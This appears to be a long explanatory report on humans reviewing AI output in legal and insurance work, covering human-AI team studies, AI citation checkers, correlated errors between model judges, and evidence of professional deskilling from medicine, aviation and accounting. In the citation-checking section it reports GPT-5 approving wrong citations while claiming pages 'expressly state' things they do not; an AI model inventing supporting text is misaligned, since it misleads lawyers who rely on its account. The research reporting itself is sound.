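*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from several fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured how well people alone, AI alone, and people with AI performed. It compared results using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of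 people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

In more than 95% of these systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, much as a claims handler does. The combination of person and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One team found that human checking lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. An AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people who saw the AI's answers reached 90%. To gain those 17 points, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong AI answers, or 63%.

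Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If that is right, a reviewer whose skill fell well below the tool's could start to do harm. But the evidence comes from different people doing different tasks, and nobody followed a reviewer whose skill declined. The result also applies better to insurance decisions than to legal drafting, because the losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For tasks in which people created something, the combination of person and AI had a small advantage (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been due to chance.

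A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and has similar results. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and had included 420 papers by October. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors could have affected the estimates.

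The better of the expert alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, because an experimenter learns which was better only after scoring the results. A firm has to choose beforehand, and for much legal and insurance work it may not leave the decision to the AI. It can still use the comparison to find tasks where its reviewers make good outputs worse.

### Handing the citation check to software

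Software might reduce the three hours the lawyer spends on the draft's authorities. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested this with 1,300 short passages. The researchers took 1,000 from appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided. The errors were nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings.

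OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search case databases, flagged 84.4% of the real errors in the 390 passages set aside for testing (its recall). Only 40.8% of its flags were right (its precision). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 55.0%. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 would flag about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The same study tested a newer system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had a higher F1 score, 68.8%. For every 100 real errors, it found 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. F1 doesn't settle which system is the better checker, because it ignores how much harm a missed error does. For the same 100 errors, GPT-5 finds about 22 more and raises about 103 more false alarms, or nearly five for each extra error. If dismissing a false alarm takes three minutes, each extra error found adds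 about a quarter of an hour of work, which is little in a lawsuit but perhaps too much for a routine letter.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The free database it used lacks some cases and often lacks the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in the database. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A subscription to a fuller database would probably remove many of these mistakes.

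Giving models better access to the cited text wouldn't prevent all citation-checking errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by giving them the text of the cited page and asking whether it supported the point. The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation was swapped for an unrelated case. When only the page number within the right case was changed, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the planted errors may have been harmless, since legal analysts disagreed with the answer key on 12% to 16% of a small sample.

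The percentages understate how worrying GPT-5's misses are, because in about two-thirds of them it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. In one example, the page cited for a rule about reading statements in context actually described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a supporting sentence, which would have reassured a lawyer who read only the explanation. But when GPT-5 missed an error in a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of those errors.

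Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages but also made them reject more correct ones. False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 in its high-effort setting would flag about 30 of them, along with 124 correct citations. A lawyer who opens every flagged page spends some extra time on the false alarms, but a program that automatically deleted every flagged citation would remove 124 correct ones along with the 30 wrong ones.

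### When one model checks another

A firm could ask a second model to look for errors the first one missed. Suppose each model misses 20% of the errors in a draft. Together they will miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they always miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about AI review of AI-written code. Models from the same family share much of their training, so a pair of them may miss nearly as many errors as one alone.

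Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Similarly, a checking model will approve a draft if it misreads an appeal ruling the same way the drafting tool did.

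More recent models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors had been unrelated.

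Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × correlation. For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. A mixed group of 11 strong and weaker models was equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong models, 91.5% of the time against 93.3%.

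*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap when models checked whether pieces of research and computer code met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on code, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes on such tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured correlation and the other overlap, and they used different tasks. Neither tested the checking of legal drafts, so a firm would have to measure how far its own tools share their errors.

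The problem could also grow. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that as models improve, errors unique to one model disappear faster than errors the models share. If so, a second model would catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. A human reviewer might then be useful even if she were less accurate than the second model, as long as she made different mistakes. That is more likely if she forms her own view before reading the draft.

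The citation tests also leave out the hardest part of the lawyer's work, finding missing rulings, because they only test whether the checker can tell if a given citation is right. To find a missing ruling, a second tool would have to research the manufacturer's question separately, and it could miss the same ruling if it searched the same database in a similar way. Suppose that software cuts the time for checking authorities from three hours to one but doesn't shorten the search for omissions. The opinion then takes three hours instead of five, and the search for omissions takes up half of that time, up from 30%. Skipping the search becomes more tempting because it would now save more time than skipping any other step.

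## Whether experienced professionals lose skill when AI does the work

A lawyer who skips the search for missing rulings saves an hour and a half on each opinion, but she also stops practising the search. After three years she may do it badly when it matters. No published study seems to have followed experienced lawyers or insurance staff through such a change. The best evidence comes from doctors, pilots and accountants, and it is mixed.

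### How a skill fades

People keep some parts of a skill much longer than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the dials and work the controls if they had learned to do so well in the first place. They had become much worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done and picturing where the aircraft was. The rules for pilots reflect this difference. A pilot may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments only within six months of last doing so.

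Nearly all of a lawyer's or an underwriter's skill is of the kind that faded. Memory research suggests that recall fades before recognition. A lawyer who has not handled a termination dispute for years may be unable to name the leading ruling but still recognize it immediately when she sees it. She also gets slower at familiar procedures and leaves out steps. Her searches get worse too, because she has to recall the terms to search for. She will probably keep her general understanding of the field longest, and she will relearn the rest faster than she first learned it.

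If skills fade in this order in legal work, a reviewer will first lose the ability to notice omissions. She can still see that a draft misstates a ruling she once knew well, because the draft reminds her of it, but she has to recall an omitted ruling without any prompt.

A lawyer who uses AI to draft opinions may not notice her skills declining while she has the tool. The draft names the cases, and because she recognises them, she feels that she could have recalled them herself. Her finished opinions are as good as before, so neither she nor her clients have a reason to worry. In the theoretical paper *Does Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance Accelerate Skill Decay and Hinder Skill Development Without Performers' Awareness?* (2024), the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and her colleagues argue that AI assistance can hide the decline in this way. Testing their argument would require having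 people work without the tool.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of how well the doctor searches. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

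Four Polish centres installed the system in late 2021, and from then on the examination date determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

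Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI could have caused these experienced doctors' detection rate to fall by a fifth within months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the same period, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. Their total workload probably rose by less than these numbers imply, since the new patients partly replaced screening patients. This replacement could also have affected the detection rate, because the patients in the second period may have differed in ways the researchers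 did not record.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that the doctors' own searching had deteriorated and the AI only partly made up for it. Another is that the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, either of which would lower both rates without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing examinations that used it with unaided ones by doctors already used to having AI.

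The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Examinations by the women account for almost two-thirds of the total fall, as calculated from the published counts. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

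Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less while the system was on. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a mark on the screen may keep waiting when the system is off. This is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and a change of routine might correct it.

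### What happened in Norway and Japan

A second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again once it was permanently withdrawn. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group was measurably worse afterwards.

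This result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. Given the study's margin of error, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough for it to weaken their skill. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, by contrast, those doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could wear off after AI is removed, which fits a habit better than a lost ability. A claims handler who gets an AI estimate with every file would have no time without AI in which to recover.

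*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre in Japan that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so gains from three more years of practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

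A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests a different danger, that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without AI. However, the researchers matched the patients rather than randomising them, so more patients with cancer may have been sent to the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, the equivalent in law would be a partner who corrects a dozen minor points flagged by software but overlooks a flaw in the main argument, even though she knows the law as well as ever.

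Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. When the Polish researchers replied to letters about their study, they called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

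### Pilots who could still fly by hand

Pilots are a useful comparison because, like reviewers, they keep working while a machine does part of the job. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, and all had learned to fly from the basic instruments, but only two ever practised with every aid switched off.

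The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While descending towards the airport on basic instruments, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 tests. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 48, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but no difference between the conditions in this phase was statistically significant. A partly automated task can evidently be harder than an entirely manual one. When pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed in 38% of tests if they flew by hand with some aids still on, but in only 6% if those aids were also off.

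The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step of the route. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in a beacon, but in five of 32 tests they missed an assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. An error of that size looks more like a forgotten or misunderstood step than clumsy flying. In another test, the researchers made instruments fail after disabling the failure warning system without telling the pilots. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with tasks that required reasoning about the flight than with hand-flying. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

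The experiment also bears on whether supervising a machine preserves a skill. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20% of the time when they used the autopilot, and 6.9% of the time when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more with the automation on tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks without it. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way, since pilots who have trouble following the navigation may be quicker to think about something else.

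Nobody tested these 16 pilots before they began using automation, so the study infers a loss from their earlier training rather than measuring it. Its findings fit the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after a break. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that professionals lose the ability to reason about a task sooner than their physical skill at it. They don't show how fast someone who keeps reading and discussing cases every day would lose that ability.

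### Accountants whose software went away

The nearest case to a law firm or an insurer is an accounting firm whose staff lost skill over several years of relying on software, described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). An earlier paper by the same group, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), appears to describe the same case and identifies the software as a program for managing fixed assets, the things a company owns and uses for years.

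Accounting for fixed assets is easy to explain but tedious to do. Suppose a company buys a van for €40,000 and expects to use it for eight years. Its accountant charges €5,000 a year against profits. If the company sells the van for €20,000 after three years, the accountant removes the remaining €25,000 from the books and records a loss of €5,000. Software is far quicker when there are thousands of assets, bought on different dates and subject to different rules, and the accountants had no daily reason to go through these steps themselves.

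Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used a program for more than a decade when a manager discontinued it, although it seemed to be working well. Without it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. Because the software works, people rely on it more and become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, stop keeping up their own skills and check its results less carefully. As their skills decline, they have more reason to rely on the software. Managers become complacent too, and both they and the workers can fail to notice the loss, so nobody has a reason to interrupt the circle.

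The case is limited evidence because it concerns one organisation, and the researchers reconstructed a decline over many years instead of testing the staff at the start and end. If staff came and went during that time, some of those who couldn't do a task may never have learned it. The software also applied fixed rules rather than using AI, and a system that makes visible mistakes more often might keep its users more alert.

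The firm's accounting manager drew a milder conclusion than the researchers. He still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). He may be right, since ten years of saved labour could easily be worth more than a few difficult months of relearning, though there are no published figures for either. But the firm learned of its problem because the software was taken away. If the software had stayed and begun to make a subtle mistake, the same accountants would have had to catch it, and they might not have known enough to do so.

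### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton had predicted this kind of decline in 1998 in their theory of technology dominance. Accounting firms were then using expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. In the first part of the theory, whether people rely on such an aid depends on their experience with the task, the task's complexity, their familiarity with the aid, and how closely the aid's approach to a problem matches their own, a match known in the theory as cognitive fit. People with little experience tend to rely on the aid regardless of the other three conditions. Experienced people tend to rely on it when the task seems complex to them, they know the aid, and its approach matches their own.

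The theory predicts that a user risks making poor decisions if the aid is far more expert than she is, because she can't tell when its advice doesn't fit the case. If her expertise matches the aid's, the theory predicts that relying on it will improve her decisions, but that continued use will deskill her over the long run. It also predicts that if a whole profession uses such aids for years, the profession's knowledge will grow more slowly, since fewer people will be working out new answers for themselves.

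The prediction for experienced reviewers is that they use AI well at first but lose skill over time. An underwriter with 20 years of experience gets good results from a scoring system because she can tell when a score makes no sense. Those results give her reason to keep using it, but with use she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognize bad scores. Cognitive fit could make this worse with language models. An AI-written opinion moves from clause to precedent to conclusion, as a lawyer's reasoning does, so an experienced lawyer may find it easier to rely on than a bare score.

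Researchers have tested the short-run predictions more directly than the long-run ones. In 2004, Arnold, Sutton and two colleagues reported an experiment with insolvency practitioners, who deal with companies that cannot pay their debts. When they used an expert system, experienced practitioners made better judgments, while novices made more biased ones. This supports the prediction about matching expertise, but a single experiment like this can't show a skill declining over years.

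A 2008 study by Carlin Dowling, Stewart Leech and Robyn Moroney came closer. It compared auditors whose firms used software that closely prescribed their work with auditors whose firms used looser software. When both groups worked without the software, the auditors used to the tighter kind identified fewer of the important risks in a client's business. This is what the theory predicts, and naming risks that nobody has listed is much like finding an omission in a draft. But the auditors worked for different firms, which may also recruit and train people differently. The study measured their knowledge only once, so it can't show whether they had forgotten the risks or never learned them.

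### How much of this applies to law and insurance

None of these groups does quite the same work as a reviewer in law or insurance, but parts of their work are similar. The table lists the closest evidence for each part.

| Part of the reviewer's skill | Nearest evidence | What she may miss if it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a ruling, exclusion or hazard that the output leaves out | Pilots' reasoning; auditors' knowledge of risks | An omission |
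| Searching a photograph or file without prompts | Endoscopists on days without AI | Damage that the estimate does not list |
| Working through a rule or calculation | Accountants and fixed assets | A premium or payment that makes no sense |
| Looking up a citation | None | Very little, since the steps are short and easy to relearn |

The comparison is weakest on speed, because a lawyer usually has time to look up what she has forgotten. But she has to realise she has forgotten something, and she is more likely to do so with a rule she half remembers than with the appeal ruling missing from the manufacturer's opinion.

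Researchers could test for skill loss directly by measuring how well reviewers work without AI, randomly assigning some of them to use it for a year while the others carry on as before, and then measuring everyone without AI again. They would plant known errors, including omissions, in the test files. After a few weeks of unaided work, they would test the AI group a third time. A decline that disappeared within days would probably be a matter of habit, while one that took months of practice to reverse would probably reflect lost knowledge or skill.

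Such a test would be large but feasible. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors at first, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. If every result were independent, each group would need to check about 350 errors. But results from the same reviewer tend to be alike, because a good reviewer catches most errors. If each person checks 20 errors and the correlation between her results is 0.1, each group would need to check about 1,000 errors, which would take roughly 50 reviewers, and a large insurer or law firm employs that many.

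No published study seems to have tested whether experienced lawyers, underwriters or claims handlers lose skill when AI does the work. The legal trials by Choi and Schwarcz and their colleagues used students and measured their work with AI, not their ability to work without it a year later. The year-long study that Worledge and colleagues are planning with the Los Angeles court could help if it also tests the staff without the assistant. Surveys of lawyers' opinions can't replace such tests, because people may not notice their own decline.

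### Which skills reviewers can afford to lose

Professions have always let some skills go. Lawyers once traced the later history of a case through printed volumes, and a lawyer who can't do that today is no worse at her job. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen writes that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from the technology. He sees a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough. That describes a partner who signs an opinion she could not have reached herself, or a claims handler who approves an estimate she cannot judge.

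Professionals who lose practice in one part of a job may also gain practice in another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on bringing every part of the bowel wall into view. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent or misleading. A law partner who no longer writes first drafts could spend the time learning more about her client's business and become better at judging whether an argument suits it. This is a reasonable hope, but the Polish study did not record where doctors directed their attention, and nobody has measured whether partners use their time this way.

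Checking alone may preserve knowledge. The pilots' results give some support for this, as does memory research, which has found that people remember material better if they try to recall it than if they reread it. A partner practises recall when she asks herself which rulings ought to be in the draft and then searches for them. If she reads the cases the tool has supplied and finds them familiar, she is practising recognition, which was likely to last longer than recall anyway. Searching for omissions is therefore the check most likely to preserve her skill, provided she still does it.

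To decide whether a skill is obsolete, a firm can ask whether a reviewer would need it to spot an error in the output. Reviewers need to know their field well enough to notice when something is missing and know where to look for it. They also need to be able to apply a court judgment or an insurance policy to unfamiliar facts, and to have a sense of what a reasonable figure looks like. Formatting citations, typing out the lines of a repair estimate and calculating quickly by hand are no longer necessary for this work. An accountant can let software calculate depreciation for 5,000 vans, but should still be able to see that a van sold in March can't be depreciating on the company's books in June.

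## How junior lawyers and insurance staff learn to judge when AI does the early work

An accountant who has forgotten how depreciation works can relearn it faster than she first learned it, but a trainee who joins after the software arrives has nothing to relearn because she never formed the skill. Her firm may not discover this for years, because the AI system makes her work look competent. Judges and senior lawyers have often warned about this problem, but few trials have tested what learners can do after AI is taken away. One of those trials used law students, and its result surprised the people who ran it.

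### What the routine work taught

At a conference on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, described how trainee lawyers traditionally learn, according to the British legal news site Legal Cheek. He said a trainee reads fifty cases and gradually gets a sense of which ones matter. She then drafts a note, and someone more experienced criticises it in detail.

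Suppose the fifty cases are about leaving a supply contract early. The first ten all seem equally important to the trainee. By the thirtieth, she has noticed that judges keep returning to the same two decisions, and that most of the others only apply them to new facts. Years later, she reads an AI draft that cites six real decisions but omits one of those two. She notices the omission because she expected to see that decision, which someone who had only ever read the tool's selections would not.

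In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline, an AI governance lawyer, calls this knowledge "doctrinal geography", a mental map of which cases are closely related and where courts disagree. She argues that a research tool gives juniors the answer without helping them build the map. Similarly, she argues that juniors who write a memo have to retrieve what they know, find the gaps and commit to a position, while those who review an AI draft start from a structure the AI chose. The paper relies on general theories of learning and has no data of its own, so it explains how the harm could happen but doesn't show that it does.

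Insurance handlers learn what a normal claim looks like by settling small ones. For example, if repairs after a kitchen leak usually cost between $2,000 and $4,000 but one valid claim in twenty exceeds $8,000, a new handler who has settled ten of these claims has a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one. The first she sees might look like fraud to her. After a hundred claims, she will have seen about five and will know what usually explains them, such as a leak that ran behind the units for weeks. If an AI then estimates $3,000 for a leak like that, she has a reason to ask what the estimate left out.

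Straight-through processing removes these ordinary claims first because they are the easiest to automate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are inflated. The system pays 900 claims, including 15 inflated ones, and refers the other 100, including 35 inflated ones. When handlers dealt with every claim, one in twenty of the claims they saw was inflated. A new handler who sees only the referred claims, about a third of which are inflated, may conclude that customers are far less honest than they are. If the insurer later asks her to audit the automatic payments, she will have to find 15 inflated claims among 900 of a kind she has never handled.

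Junior underwriters have learned more from colleagues than from losses, since years may pass before a fire shows that a premium was too low. For example, a trainee might work out terms for a bakery and be told by a senior underwriter that she forgot the timber yard next door. She then checks for timber yards from that point on. If an AI system suggests the premium first, the trainee can agree with it without working out a figure of her own for the senior underwriter to correct.

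### Which repetition taught nothing

Lawyers who welcome AI say that much of the routine work juniors used to do wasted their time. A company lawyer quoted in LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* calls drafting and marking up documents "often just drudgery" and expects little harm to juniors if AI takes it over. The Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026), an article by a panellist at an event held by the legal AI company Harvey, also argues that not all of the struggle of a junior's early years built judgment.

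Some repetitive tasks surely teach juniors very little. A trainee learns little law by correcting the format of citations, and copying a customer's address from a form into a database teaches no one to assess a claim, because neither task involves a decision. Repetition is more likely to teach when the junior has to commit to an answer that might be wrong and then finds out whether it was. For example, a trainee reviewing fifty cases learns this way each time she marks one as important and her supervisor crosses it out.

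A junior can also stop learning from a task after a while. In a large lawsuit, she might sort 10,000 emails into relevant and irrelevant. From the first few hundred, she learns how people in that company talk about a deal they regret, and a colleague corrects her mistakes. She learns little from the last 9,000, so she would lose little if software sorted them. But a firm that automates the whole job also removes the part she learns from, and nobody seems to have measured how many emails a junior needs to sort before she stops learning much.

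Drafting can teach a beginner more than the company lawyer suggests. A trainee writing her first confidentiality clause has to think about who might want to disclose what, and she may never do so if AI drafts the clause for her.

### The Minnesota trial

Four professors at the University of Minnesota Law School designed an experiment to test whether AI does this sort of damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026) predicted that students who used AI to understand some legal materials would do worse when they later had to reason about those materials alone. They registered the prediction in advance so that they could not change it to fit the results.

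About 100 second- and third-year students took part in an experiment in the autumn of 2025. They worked on servitudes on personal property, an area of law few students know. These servitudes are restrictions that stay with an object when someone else buys it. Each participant played a junior lawyer whose supervising partner sent requests by email, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the beginning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks.

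| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarising the law from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

Schwarcz explained the researchers' instructions to the early-AI group on a podcast, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, published by the American Arbitration Association. The students uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to state the rule. They then had to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's answer against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear or incomplete.

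With Gemini, the average student's first memo ranked at the 71st percentile for quality, compared with the 25th without it, according to an article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. In the test without sources, the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. The early-AI group did better than the control group on the third task, where the professors had expected it to struggle.

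When the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first memo, the advantage in the third task disappeared. Schwarcz thinks the advantage clearly arose because Gemini had helped students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding after losing the tool.

But students could also consult their memos from the first task during the third, and the early-AI group had much better memos. A student with an excellent summary of the law can apply it well without understanding it any better than other students do. The adjustment can't separate the effect of better understanding from that of a better memo, because a good memo would help in either case. The test without sources is a cleaner measure of what students knew, and it showed no difference. However, it had only six questions and could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

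The trial therefore gives good evidence that careful use of AI did not noticeably harm short-term understanding, and weaker evidence that it improved reasoning. A junior who takes good AI-assisted notes into a meeting may well perform better there, which has some value to the client, but her performance doesn't show that she could have written the notes herself.

### How much the time limit mattered

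In *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to properly absorb unfamiliar law and write about it. If so, the comparison was between AI-assisted reading and hurried reading.

Schwarcz replied that the sources came to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, that the memo needed only about 750 words, and that he and his colleagues had tested the time limit beforehand. Students in the control group took 69.46 minutes on average, which he sees as a sign that they had enough time. They also had a financial incentive to do well.

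An average so close to the limit is weak support for Schwarcz's view, since it could also mean that many students ran out of time. But reading 5,000 words takes perhaps 25 minutes, which leaves a fair amount of time to write a short memo. The researchers don't know how students divided their time between reading and writing, so the objection remains open. Schwarcz adds that lawyers often work to tight deadlines anyway. That is a reason to think the trial was realistic, but a junior lawyer in practice could reread the sources the next morning.

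The reader also mentioned that the early-AI group took 61 minutes, which Schwarcz did not dispute. That was only about eight minutes, or 12%, less than the control group took. The students still spent an hour on five short sources, with a tool that could summarise them in seconds. A firm that buys AI to do an hour's work in fifteen minutes would be using it quite differently from the students in the trial.

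### What happened to the best memos

In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini. Students with weak memos improved them, while those with strong memos tended to make them worse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the lowest scorers gained nearly two points and that some of the best memos lost up to eight.

Schwarcz speculates that the students, who had been working for nearly three hours, were tired and let through small wording changes by Gemini that blurred distinctions or introduced repetition. This was partly because writers who know what they meant don't easily notice when a reworded sentence no longer means what they intended. If so, the people best able to check the changes failed to catch the problems. They had just shown that they could produce a better memo than the one they handed in.

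However, nobody revised their memo without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the damage was due to AI. Tired people can also make good work worse when they revise it without AI. Some of the average fall may be regression to the mean, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, although a drop of eight points is hard to explain that way.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025) found that GPT-4 helped weaker students and harmed the strongest. Schwarcz says on the podcast that everyone gained in his later trial with o1-preview and Vincent AI, including the high performers. Better models may have removed the earlier harm, in which case the Minnesota result may apply only to polishing finished work under time pressure.

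### Pupils in Turkey

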